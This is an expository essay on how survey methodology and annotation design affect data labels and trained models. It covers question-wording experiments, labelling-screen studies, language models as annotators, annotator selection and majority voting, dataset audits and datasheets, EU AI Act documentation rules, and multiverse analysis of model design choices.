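In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, a random half of a sample of Americans said whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half said whether it should forbid them. According to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75 percent would not allow the speeches but only 54 percent would forbid them, though the two answers ought to mean the same thing. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, warns that double-digit gaps like this are the exception. In a 1989 survey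 about a speech by an "admitted communist", 34 percent would forbid it and 35 percent would not allow it.

*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) reports ten experiments on why the gap arises. People translate similar attitudes into "yes" or "no" differently depending on the verb. Someone mildly uneasy about such speeches may find a ban too harsh but also not want to say she would allow them, so she answers "no" to both questions. If so, neither 75 nor 54 percent is the true share of opponents. The verb changes how strongly people must disapprove to count as opposed, without changing their opinions.

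Other changes in wording work by bringing a value to mind. In 1974 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a person should be allowed to speak publicly against religion, and 65.8 percent agreed. When the question said "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7 percent did. In *Lack of replication or generalization?* (2022), Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. Adding "freedom" raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands but not in the other six. The word had this effect only where freedom is an especially prominent value. The researchers judged its prominence from European survey data and, less convincingly, from the words of national anthems.

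The order of questions can have a similar effect. In 1948, 37 percent of Americans said that communist reporters should be allowed into the country to report home. Among those first asked about letting American reporters into a communist country, 73 percent said so, presumably because they wanted to be even-handed. Silber and colleagues note that when other researchers repeated this in 36 samples, the effect was statistically significant in only about a third, though it was clear in the combined data.

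### Labelling as a survey

In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that collecting labels is much like running a survey. Like a survey respondent, an annotator has to understand a question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and fit it to the available answers. Many people take short cuts, such as picking the first reasonable answer or the same answer every time. Survey researchers call this "satisficing".

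Some findings from survey research also apply to labelling. Respondents rarely click on a definition if they think they already know the term, so annotators may not read a careful definition of hate speech if it is behind a link. When asked to "select all that apply", people tend to tick one or two boxes and skim the rest. Separate yes-or-no questions make them consider each option, although some people will say "yes" to everything. Showing annotators a suggested label saves time, but they may stop looking for mistakes in it.

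Unlike most survey respondents, annotators also answer the same question about hundreds of similar items. They get tired, and an extremely hateful post may make the next one look mild. Eckman and colleagues point out that a pollster wants to know what share of a population holds a view, whereas a developer wants a model that can label new items. A shift in the share of annotators who choose a label still affects the model, because under squared loss its best prediction is the average label.

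### Five screens for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how much the design of the labelling screen alone can change labels and the models trained on them. They chose 3,000 tweets from an older collection, deliberately including many that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five screen designs. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets. Each tweet got three sets of labels per design.

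| Design | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C. Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D. Hate speech for every tweet, then offensive language for every tweet | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E. Offensive language for every tweet, then hate speech for every tweet | 59.0% | 31.8% |

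Design A produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as research on "select all that apply" would predict. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. In designs D and E, annotators gave each label less often when it came in the second half of the session. The researchers suggest fatigue as a possible reason.

These differences are poor evidence that people disagree about values, since people don't change their minds about what counts as hate speech when they start a second batch of tweets. But the differences are systematic, so hiring more annotators to use the same screen would not average them out. A filter trained on labels from D would probably remove more posts than one trained on labels from A, with fewer misses and more false alarms. The choice of screen can therefore favour one side of that trade-off, even if the designer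 only wanted to save clicks.

The size and even the direction of such effects are hard to predict. In a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, annotators called 40.0 percent of tweets offensive when they saw both labels on one screen. Splitting the task over two screens lowered this to 35.4 or 33.8 percent, depending on the order, but raised the rate in the 2023 study. The order also affected hate speech labels more in the 2022 experiment. Annotators applied that label to 46.6 percent of tweets when it came first and 39.3 percent when it came second, compared with 29.6 and 28.2 percent in conditions B and C of the 2023 study.

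Kern and colleagues next trained a separate set of models on each design's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750. They used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that is tiny by current standards. On test labels pooled from all five designs, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases) ranged from 77.2 to 80.2 percent for offensive language and from 68.1 to 70.4 percent for hate speech. For offensive language, the models trained on design A's labels did worst, and their predictions differed most from those of the other models.

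Those gaps are modest. The models also did no better on test labels from the screen design used for their training labels than on test labels from the other designs, which suggests that they had not learned a distinct idea of hate speech from each design. The experiment shows that screen design can affect a trained model, but it is weak evidence about how large the effect would be in a large model today.

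### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, which avoids the problem of bored labellers. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, proposed four criteria for judging AI in survey work: validity, performance, reliability and sensitivity. Validity here is close to construct validity, and reliability again means getting consistent results from the same procedure. Performance is how well the model does the task by some chosen measure, such as agreement with human coders. A model is sensitive if its results change when researchers make reasonable changes to the prompt, the data or the model itself.

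Rothschild and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for the rest, because a model without it may score well at a different task from the intended one. Running a model twice and comparing the answers tests only reliability.

Comparing sets of labels requires some care, because two sets can agree often by chance. If each marks a random 30 percent of tweets as hate speech, they will agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 percent of tweets. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

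κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two sets agree on 90 percent of tweets, κ = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more sets of labels.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They kept the definitions constant and tested 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the models labelled offensive language first, hate speech first or each separately, whether they received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether they had to state their confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each version.

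The median kappa was 0.91 when the researchers repeated the same design with the same model, and 0.76 when they changed only the design. If 30 percent of tweets are hate speech, these figures correspond to agreement on roughly 96 and 90 percent of tweets. The median kappa between the models and the human majority was only 0.54.

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent across the 84 combinations of model and design. Much of that range came from the choice of model. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6 percent of tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8 percent. OpenAI made both models, so different corporate values are unlikely to fully explain the gap.

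The effect of changing the design also varied between models. Showing tweets in batches raised the hate-speech rate for three models and lowered it for four. These mixed results don't appear to reflect a value judgement. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share for models by 2.7 points. A company that tests its questions on people therefore can't assume that a model's labels will change in the same way.

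Reiter and colleagues compared models with people using the standard deviation of the labelling rate across designs. They left out the designs that asked for confidence, because the human annotators never had to state theirs. For hate speech, the standard deviation was 5.1 percentage points for the models and 2.7 for people, and for offensive language it was 4.6 and 3.3. The comparison is rough because the designs were not identical. But the human figures probably overstate the effect of design, because each human design also had different annotators, which adds some variation.

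An analyst who labelled 3,000 tweets with one model and one design would normally report the hate-speech rate with a margin of about 1.7 points either way. After adding the variation between runs, designs and models, Reiter and colleagues put the margin at 17.7 points. They neither tested whether the labels were valid nor trained models on them, so the consequences for a trained model are unknown.

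### Whose answers become labels

The answers also depend on whom developers ask. OpenAI used about 40 contractors as labellers for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documentation of six language model families and found that the early projects that described their annotators used 30 to 40 people, mostly under 35 and highly educated. Candidates typically had to show that they could read carefully and understand the guidelines, and that their ratings of test cases agreed with the development team's.

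Testing for agreement removes careless annotators, but it can also remove a point of view. Suppose 60 percent of careful candidates consider a certain kind of joke harmful and 40 percent don't. Two of them picked at random will agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the developers consider the jokes harmful and hire only people who match their ratings, agreement rises to 100 percent, even though the jokes are no easier to judge. The labels then reflect the developers' view on a contested question, and the high agreement hides the fact that careful candidates disagreed.

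This describes early practice. Companies later collected millions of comparisons, began to replace many human judgements with those of other models, and stopped publishing details. Chalkidis found no information about how the recent projects selected or trained their annotators, so outsiders can't tell whether the annotators have become more varied.

Annotators often have little say over what their labels mean. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews. In one project in Sofia, a client wanted labels for the faces in what looked like people's phone photos. Its emailed instructions listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Nearly all the company's workers were refugees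 from the Middle East, and the list had no obvious label for people like them. Yet the annotators found the task easy, and the one who managed the project said nobody had asked him about it. The founder said that when in doubt, they usually obeyed the client.

In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked the team to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station but didn't provide categories. The annotators began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an ambulance needed its own class. A quality analyst said that they tried to guess what the client would value most.

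Miceli and colleagues argue that research on biased labels has focused too much on annotators' personal opinions and too little on the people who instruct them. Their evidence supports this for the projects they observed, but they chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected decisions there to be easier to trace. Following instructions isn't a fault in itself, and census interviewers do it too. Uniform rules for outlining a dent in a car door hardly involve a contested value, but a client's list of ethnicities does. Consistent labels would show only that the annotators had applied that list consistently.

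Some newer datasets do the opposite and collect personal opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their instructions were to judge responses by their own opinion instead of an external rubric. A labelling company paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, whereas the Buenos Aires annotators had earned $1.70.

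*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends recording annotators' backgrounds so that developers can balance the pool or correct for imbalance afterwards by poststratification, a standard survey technique. Suppose annotators under 35 call 20 percent of comments toxic and older ones call 40 percent toxic. If 80 percent of the annotators are under 35, the overall rate is 24 percent. If only 30 percent of the platform's users are under 35, reweighting the two groups to match gives 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 34 percent. This correction works only if the annotators in each age group resemble the users of that age. The developer also has to decide whether the labels should represent a platform's users, a country's adults or the people the comments insult, a contested value judgement that weighting cannot settle.

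### When a majority vote is justified

Developers usually collect several labels per item and keep the most common one. This makes sense if there is one right answer and annotators sometimes miss it. If each annotator is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90 percent of the time and a majority of five 94 percent.

If annotators disagree because they hold different views, a vote identifies the majority's view. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a comment toxic after careful thought and 40 percent would not. A panel of three would return "toxic" about 65 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98 percent of the time. The larger panel identifies the majority's view more reliably, but its result doesn't show that the minority made a mistake.

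Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model for telling these situations apart. The label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on five things:

| Term | Meaning | Example for a comment |
|---|---|---|
| μ_j | The reading that annotators share | Most people find it insulting |
| δ_ij | One annotator's settled departure from that reading | She thinks mocking politicians is fine |
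| β_j | The difficulty of the item | It may be sarcastic, and there is no context |
| ρ_i | An annotator's general tendency | He often misses subtle insults |
| σ_ijt | A lapse on one occasion | She clicks the wrong button |

A majority vote is good at removing lapses, which are noise. It also helps with individual tendencies if these differ between annotators. It can't correct errors caused by a comment that misleads everybody or by a screen that all the annotators used. Contested values are most likely to appear in δ_ij, but a settled departure can also occur because an annotator doesn't know a dialect. Values can also affect ρ_i. An annotator may be strict out of carelessness, or because they have decided that missing real abuse is worse than flagging a harmless joke.

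Researchers need more than one round of labels to separate the terms. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, and explained their answers. Two months later the same people judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects her own earlier answer probably made a mistake the first time, whereas one who stands by it when the others disagree may have a different but coherent reading.

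When Chew and colleagues counted every answer that differed from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 for items and 0.30 for annotators on the model's scale). When they counted only the answers that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, the variation was almost entirely between annotators (0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators). Some pairs of people also accepted each other's answers more readily than other pairs did. The researchers conclude that individual readings describe this task better than a single truth does.

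That conclusion is plausible but rests on four annotators. The 16 pairings in the analysis include each person judging their own answers, so part of the pattern may come from people agreeing with themselves. Chew and colleagues also caution that two annotators may agree because they share a rule of thumb or the same training, which would not make their reading equally valid. And since the task was about logic and language, stable disagreement needn't involve values.

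They recommend a single consensus label when differences between items account for most of the disagreement and annotators otherwise behave alike. When stable differences between people account for most of it, they recommend keeping the individual labels. Developers can apply a simpler version of the analysis to any dataset that keeps several individual labels per item. Nvidia's preference dataset HelpSteer2 originally gave only the mean of several annotators' scores, though a later update added the individual scores. With only the mean, a response that five people all scored 3 looks the same as one that they scored 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5.

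## Audits that reconstruct how a dataset was made

A dataset may keep only the average of its annotators' scores. By reading the original team's files and talking to its members, an auditor may still find out how much the annotators disagreed and why the team discarded the individual scores.

### Infrastructural inversion

Geoffrey Bowker called this kind of study "infrastructural inversion" in 1994, and Bowker and Star made it the method of *Sorting Things Out*. Inversion means examining the classifications and technical standards that people have stopped noticing, and considering whether these caused things that people usually attribute to talent, taste or new ideas. Bowker and Star borrow an example from the sociologist Howard Becker. Concerts usually last about three hours, and parking attendants, ticket takers and theatre owners arrange their work around that length. An eight-hour piece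 would be very expensive to stage, whatever audiences might think of it.

Bowker and Star compare their work to that of an urban historian who goes back through highway permits and zoning decisions. For a dataset, the equivalent records are drafts of the labelling instructions, pilot results, contracts with clients, questions from annotators and the code that deleted items. Drafts are especially useful because a sentence cut from one version to the next is often a rejected option. The published paper usually reveals less because its authors wrote it after making their choices.

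The auditor should interview the people who followed the instructions as well as the people who wrote them. At the labelling company in Sofia that Miceli and colleagues visited, an auditor could not have learned from the client's list of ethnicities what the annotators did with faces that fitted none of them. In a project described in *Data Practices* (Ruppert and Scheel, 2021), researchers sat in on meetings at European statistical offices, as well as interviewing the statisticians, to see how methods for counting groups such as refugees and homeless people took shape. Ruppert and Scheel acknowledge that some of those statisticians may disagree with their interpretations. To account for such disagreement, an auditor can show a draft to the people it describes and print their objections.

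For each decision, the auditor tries to establish what else the team considered, why it chose as it did, and whether the data needed to reverse the choice still exist. An email from the week of the decision is better evidence of the team's reasons than memories are, because people tend to remember their decisions as more deliberate than they were. Sometimes an auditor can work without either. Ding and colleagues recovered the incomes missing from UCI Adult by matching its columns to the original survey, but they did not recover the reasons for the income cut-off.

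### A genealogy of machine learning data

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, turned inversion into a research programme for benchmark datasets, the shared collections on which researchers compare their models. They call it a genealogy, after the philosopher Michel Foucault's method of tracing how a practice that now seems natural came about. It has four questions:

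1. How do the makers of datasets describe and justify their decisions? Researchers read the papers and documentation closely, as texts.
2. What were the history and circumstances of each dataset's creation? Researchers pick a few influential datasets and interview their creators and other people who worked on them.
3. How did some datasets become authoritative, and how does that affect research? Researchers study citations and the links between institutions.
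4. How do people collect, select and label data today? Researchers spend time in laboratories and watch, because much of the negotiation leaves no written record.

The third question matters because a few datasets dominate the field. Communications of the ACM describes a study by Bernard Koch, Denton and others of five years of papers on a website that tracks machine learning research. Eight datasets, including ImageNet, each appeared more than 500 times, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers. Denton and colleagues compare such datasets to the fruit fly, which biologists adopted partly because it is cheap and easy to handle. Explaining why researchers settled on these datasets requires historical research as well as counts.

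Denton, Hanna and three colleagues then applied the method to ImageNet in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021). They analysed the main texts about ImageNet's creation and influence and found three recurring assumptions: that progress comes from gathering more data, that computation can establish what an image means, and that labelling work can remain hidden.

ImageNet's makers said they aimed to "map out the entire world of objects" (quoted in a talk by Hanna, 2023). They decided what each picture showed by agreement among online workers. Högberg and colleagues, drawing on the ImageNet history, put the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries. The makers assumed that these workers' answers would reflect a universal understanding of each concept. That assumption is harmless for "beagle" but much riskier for "bridegroom", since workers in Jaipur and Ohio may expect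 a bridegroom to wear different clothes.

Interviews can also reveal why a dataset was made the way it was. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, told Quartz in 2017 that the team first planned to pay undergraduates to find the pictures, but calculated that this would take about 90 years. It then tried having algorithms choose the pictures, but gave this up because the dataset would have been limited to what algorithms could already recognize. The team therefore had both a practical reason and a sensible scientific reason to use tens of thousands of anonymous workers. Someone who looked only at the finished dataset might have guessed that the team didn't care who did the labelling.

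The three assumptions are an interpretation of what ImageNet's makers wrote, and other readers could group the same passages differently.

### Statistical quality reports and datasheets

Official statistics are easier to audit because statistical offices publish much of what an auditor would look for. European offices write quality reports that define the main concepts, describe the population covered and estimate the errors. Classification manuals explain where difficult cases go. In the international classification of occupations, for instance, the entry for a group of jobs lists related jobs that are classified elsewhere.

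Statistical offices also announce breaks in a series, the points at which a new definition or method makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, marks them with a "b" beside the number. In 1994 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted its current, narrower definition of discouraged workers. The change roughly halved the count, and a reader who missed the notice might have mistaken this for a real decline.

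Machine learning researchers have proposed similar documents. Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed datasheets in 2018. A datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's makers about its purpose, contents, collection and recommended uses. Ciston quotes the hope of Gebru and colleagues that it would prompt reflection on "any underlying assumptions". The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, which focus on whose language the dataset contains and who labelled it. Dataset cards are the pages that accompany datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models.

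| Document | The construct | What is left out | Rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical quality report | Definitions of the main concepts | Population covered, people missed, non-response | Not usually, apart from changes over time |
| Classification manual | Definition of each class | Related cases that belong elsewhere | Sometimes, in notes on changes since the last edition |
| Notice of a break in a series | What changed in the definition or method | Who moved in or out of the count | Yes, because the old definition is one |
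| Datasheet | Purpose, and whether values were observed, reported or inferred | Missing data, sampling, unsuitable uses | No direct question |
| Data statement | Goals in choosing the texts | Which texts, speakers and dialects are included | No direct question |
| Dataset card | Task and labelling process | Selection criteria and known limitations | Partly, through the reasons for major choices |

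The last column is the weakest for both traditions. Statistical offices do better mainly because they repeat their surveys for decades. When they change a definition, users who relied on the old one demand an explanation. Most datasets appear only once, so nobody has an earlier version to compare them with.

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) recommend that dataset makers record, as archivists do, what they exclude from a collection as well as what they add. Archives employ full-time curators for this, and nobody could write a reason for keeping or removing each of the billions of pages in a web crawl. But a developer could store each filtering rule with a random sample of a thousand pages it removed, which would take up almost no space.

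Högberg and colleagues would add questions to the datasheet about how other choices could have changed the outcome, and about the conditions a new setting must meet before someone reuses the data. They found that the documentation for ImageNet's widely used 1,000-category version doesn't explain enough about its sources, classes and labellers for others to judge whether the dataset suits their needs. The accompanying paper has more detail but doesn't discuss the effect of other choices.

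### How much of the documentation people fill in

Popular datasets tend to have more complete documentation than others. In a paper published in 2024, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 dataset cards, the forms used to document datasets on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent of the cards had all the recommended sections, compared with 7.9 percent for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Most datasets on the site had no card, but those with cards accounted for the great majority of downloads.

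Missing documentation does little harm when nobody uses the dataset. The existing documentation is more worrying because makers wrote most about what the dataset contains and how they had structured it, and least about the considerations for using it, where limitations and biases belong.

A complete form can also be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data come from, checked more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 percent of them and had error rates above 50 percent, though these figures may have improved since. Makers are probably no more accurate about what their labels measure, which is harder to check than a licence and easier to describe vaguely.

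Denton and colleagues cite a 2020 review of more than a hundred articles that analysed Twitter data. The review found no consistent practice for documenting how people had labelled the tweets.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies that develop high-risk AI systems to address what they assume their data measure. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what these companies' data governance practices must cover. The list includes design choices, the origin of the data, labelling, likely biases, gaps and, in paragraph 2(d), the formulation of assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent".

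This comes close to a legal duty to name the construct. The maker of a tool like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have to write something like "we assume that spending on care represents the need for it", and a doctor reading that might well object. The paragraph doesn't require the company to test the assumption or to say what other targets it considered, though other paragraphs require it to assess whether the data are suitable and to look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination.

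The binding text of the article requires datasets to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", in view of the system's purpose. For systems that don't involve training a model on data, the requirements cover only the test data. The Commission's summary makes the article sound stricter. According to the summary, datasets must be "free of errors", and the requirements apply to all datasets in high-risk systems.

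High-risk systems are either those put to sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing, or AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Wide use alone does not make a general chatbot high-risk, so most preference datasets will fall outside Article 10.

No company has to comply with the article yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without anyone having to state what its labels measure.

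The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. Companies that follow such standards are presumed compliant. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared that month and the rest were still in development.

Companies will also have to keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents, including the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the main classification choices, what the system is designed to optimise for, and datasheets describing how the company obtained, selected and labelled its training data. The file covers more than an ordinary datasheet does, but it still has no explicit place for rejected labels or categories. It is meant for regulators and the bodies that certify products, so researchers and the people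 affected by a system may never see it.

Makers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (2025), written by lawyers and published by the Law Society of Ireland, describes this summary as giving an overall picture of the data without precise detail. A summary that lists the main websites in a dataset won't show how their pages were filtered for quality.

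### Cost, secrecy and paperwork

Critics can fairly say that such requirements are expensive. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. *TechOps* (2025) provides templates for the Act's technical documentation, which help a little, but filling them in is easier than interviewing a dozen people and reading three years of messages, which could take an auditor weeks.

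Högberg and colleagues reply that documentation takes work but is necessary for using a dataset properly. They cite research on open collections of MRI scans, in which undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. Performance dropped by 47 percent on newly collected scans. This is a good argument for documenting the processing, though it doesn't show that every choice deserves a page. A team can write "we dropped the 'unsure' button because it slowed people down" in a minute on the day it happens, whereas an auditor may need a week to discover it five years later. It would make sense to require short notes from everyone and keep full reconstructions for datasets that are very widely used or that affect people's rights.

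Secrecy is a harder problem. A company may not want competitors to read its labelling instructions, and a spammer who knows how a filter scores pages can write pages to pass it. Annotators may speak less freely if their employer will read the transcript. Confidential access solves some of this. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a company's documentation through the market regulator when they need it for their work. But outsiders then have to trust the regulator to notice a questionable label, and a regulator checking hundreds of files may only confirm that each has the right headings.

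Denton and colleagues themselves cite an argument by Deirdre Mulligan and colleagues that showing people the inside of a system achieves little if nobody can change it. They want datasets to be contestable, so that people with relevant knowledge can challenge a choice and get it revised. There is some evidence that scrutiny leads to revision, since ImageNet's makers removed many of its person categories around the time that Crawford and Paglen ridiculed them. But the makers said they had begun their review about a year earlier, so outside criticism may have influenced only the timing or publicity of the removal.

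Reconstructing a dataset's history can't show how a choice affected a model. A team may have picked its annotators carelessly and still got good labels, or argued for months about a definition that had almost no effect. But reconstruction identifies alternatives worth testing and sometimes makes a test possible. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's published procedure to collect new test images. Högberg and colleagues quote the 2019 finding that changing the sampling strategy alone could alter accuracy "by a large amount". Recht's team could run that comparison only because ImageNet's makers had described how they selected pictures.

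### An audit record for "helpful answer"

Suppose a company is building a chatbot that advises tenants. To train its reward model, it shows annotators pairs of answers and has three of them choose the more helpful answer in each pair. It collects 50,000 pairs after a pilot with 2,000. A year later, an auditor reads the files, interviews five people and fills in this record. All the details are invented.

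| What the team did | What it rejected, and why | Evidence | Can a later user reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined "helpful" as the answer the annotator would rather receive | Asking tenants three months later whether the advice had worked. This was too slow. | Planning memo | No, because nobody collected the outcomes |
| Hired general contractors | Housing advisers, who cost six times as much | Budget and two interviews | Partly, by paying advisers to judge a sample |
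| Made annotators pick a winner | A "neither is helpful" button, which slowed the pilot | Pilot results and messages | Only for the pilot pairs |
| Told annotators that a refusal always loses | An exception for requests to help break the law. A manager deleted it and doesn't remember why. | Second and third drafts of the instructions | Yes, by finding the refusals and judging them again |
| Dropped requests in Spanish, 9 percent of the total | Hiring bilingual annotators, for whom there was no budget | Cleaning code and one interview | Yes, because the company kept the requests |
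| Stored only the majority's choice | Nothing. Nobody thought of keeping the separate votes. | Database and three interviews | No, because the votes are gone |

The first decision depends on a contested value. A tenant who has missed the deadline for challenging an eviction may prefer a reassuring answer on the day she receives it, but be better off with one that tells her to find a lawyer. The company had a good practical reason not to wait three months, so the auditor records the value as an assumption behind the label, not as the team's motive.

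In the pilot, annotators pressed the "neither" button for 360 of the 2,000 pairs, or 18 percent. If the main dataset is similar, annotators would have called the winning answer unhelpful in about 9,000 of its 50,000 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs learns which answer is better, but not that both are bad. The auditor marks the 9,000 figure as an estimate because the pilot used easier questions.

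The rule about refusals may matter most, since it rewards the chatbot for helping a landlord who wants to change the locks while a tenant is at work. It also takes little work to reverse. The auditor finds 1,400 pairs in which exactly one answer is a refusal, and recommends that housing advisers judge them again with the deleted exception restored. The auditor also recommends either labelling the Spanish requests or describing the dataset as the preferences of English-speaking contractors, which is more accurate than "helpful answers".

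## Audits that test what the decisions did to the model

After housing advisers relabel the 1,400 refusal pairs, the company with the tenants' chatbot can train one reward model on the old labels and another on the new ones. If both give similar scores to answers that help a landlord change the locks, the deleted exception made little difference. But a dataset usually depends on dozens of decisions, and changing one may affect the model only if another changes too.

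### Training a model under every combination

Multiverse analysis tests many decisions together. Researchers list the decisions they could reasonably have made differently, repeat the analysis under every combination of options, and report the full range of results. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the method to psychology in 2016, when researchers were struggling to reproduce many of the field's published results.

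In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients and 50 places in a care programme. It trains a model to recognise high-need patients and offers places to the 50 with the highest scores. The team has three decisions to make:

- The target can be next year's cost or next year's flare-ups of chronic conditions.
- Patients can count as high-need if they are in the top 3, 5 or 10 percent on that target.
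- If a blood test is missing, the team can treat the result as normal or estimate it from similar patients.

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 models. One patient, Rosa, has missed several blood tests because she couldn't get time off work. The table gives her rank under each model, and she gets a place if she is in the first 50.

| Target | Missing tests | Top 3% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
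| Cost | Treated as normal | 88 | 81 | 74 |
| Cost | Estimated | 63 | 57 | 48 |
| Flare-ups | Treated as normal | 59 | 52 | 46 |
| Flare-ups | Estimated | 31 | 27 | 22 |

Rosa gets a place under five of the 12 models. Switching the target from cost to flare-ups raises her rank by 29 on average, estimating the missing tests raises it by 25, and widening the high-need group from 3 to 10 percent raises it by 13.

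Rosa ranks 88th if the hospital uses cost as the target, sets the cut-off at 3 percent and fills in missing tests with normal values. Changing any one of these decisions still leaves her without a place, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered for her. But changing both the target and the rule for missing tests moves her up to 31st.

### 61,440 models of health insurance

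Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted multiverse analysis to machine learning in *One Model Many Scores*. Their models predicted whether low-income Americans under 65 had public health insurance, using a dataset that Ding and colleagues built alongside ACSIncome. They varied nine design decisions, including which columns to leave out, how to group ages and where to set the cut-off for the final prediction. The combinations produced 61,440 models.

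For each model, the researchers compared the rates of true positives and false positives between racial groups and recorded the larger of the two gaps. The models' scores ranged from 0 (no gap) to 1, the highest possible. The scores correlated only weakly (0.15) with a standard measure of performance, so a developer could often have found a fairer model that performed about as well.

The most influential decision was whether to divide the data into training and test sets purely at random or to keep the proportions of certain groups the same in both, a choice few people would connect with fairness. It accounted for 37.5 percent of the variation in the fairness score, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3 percent.

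Simson and colleagues then kept the models the same and tested them in 28 ways, such as only on people in Los Angeles or with all racial minorities combined into one group. For 94.51 percent of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across these tests. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing the right test, which the researchers call "fairness hacking".

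Part of the alarming 94.51 percent figure probably comes from an unstable score. When the researchers kept racial groups separate, they used the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01 percent of the data. With only one or two people to count in that group, a single prediction can move its rate from 0 to 1.

All 61,440 models also had the same target, so the study can't show what would have happened if the researchers had tried to predict who needed insurance instead of who had it. A multiverse analysis can detect the effects only of alternatives that somebody thought of and could get data for.

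### Cost and the choice of alternatives

Small classifiers take little time to train, but testing every combination of ten yes-or-no decisions requires training 1,024 of them. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1 percent of their results was enough to identify the most influential decisions, but not to rank the minor ones accurately. Testing one finished model in 28 ways takes even less computation.

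Almost no auditor could afford to train a current large language model even 12 times. An auditor could instead train small models, as the FineWeb team did to compare filters, or repeat only the later rounds of training. Either approach may miss effects that appear only in the full-sized model.

A team can also reduce the work of an audit by writing its data-cleaning code with each decision as a setting, so that it can test an alternative later by changing one line. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied multiverse analysis to a study of code reviews by rewriting the original data-processing script in this way, then running it once for every combination of settings.

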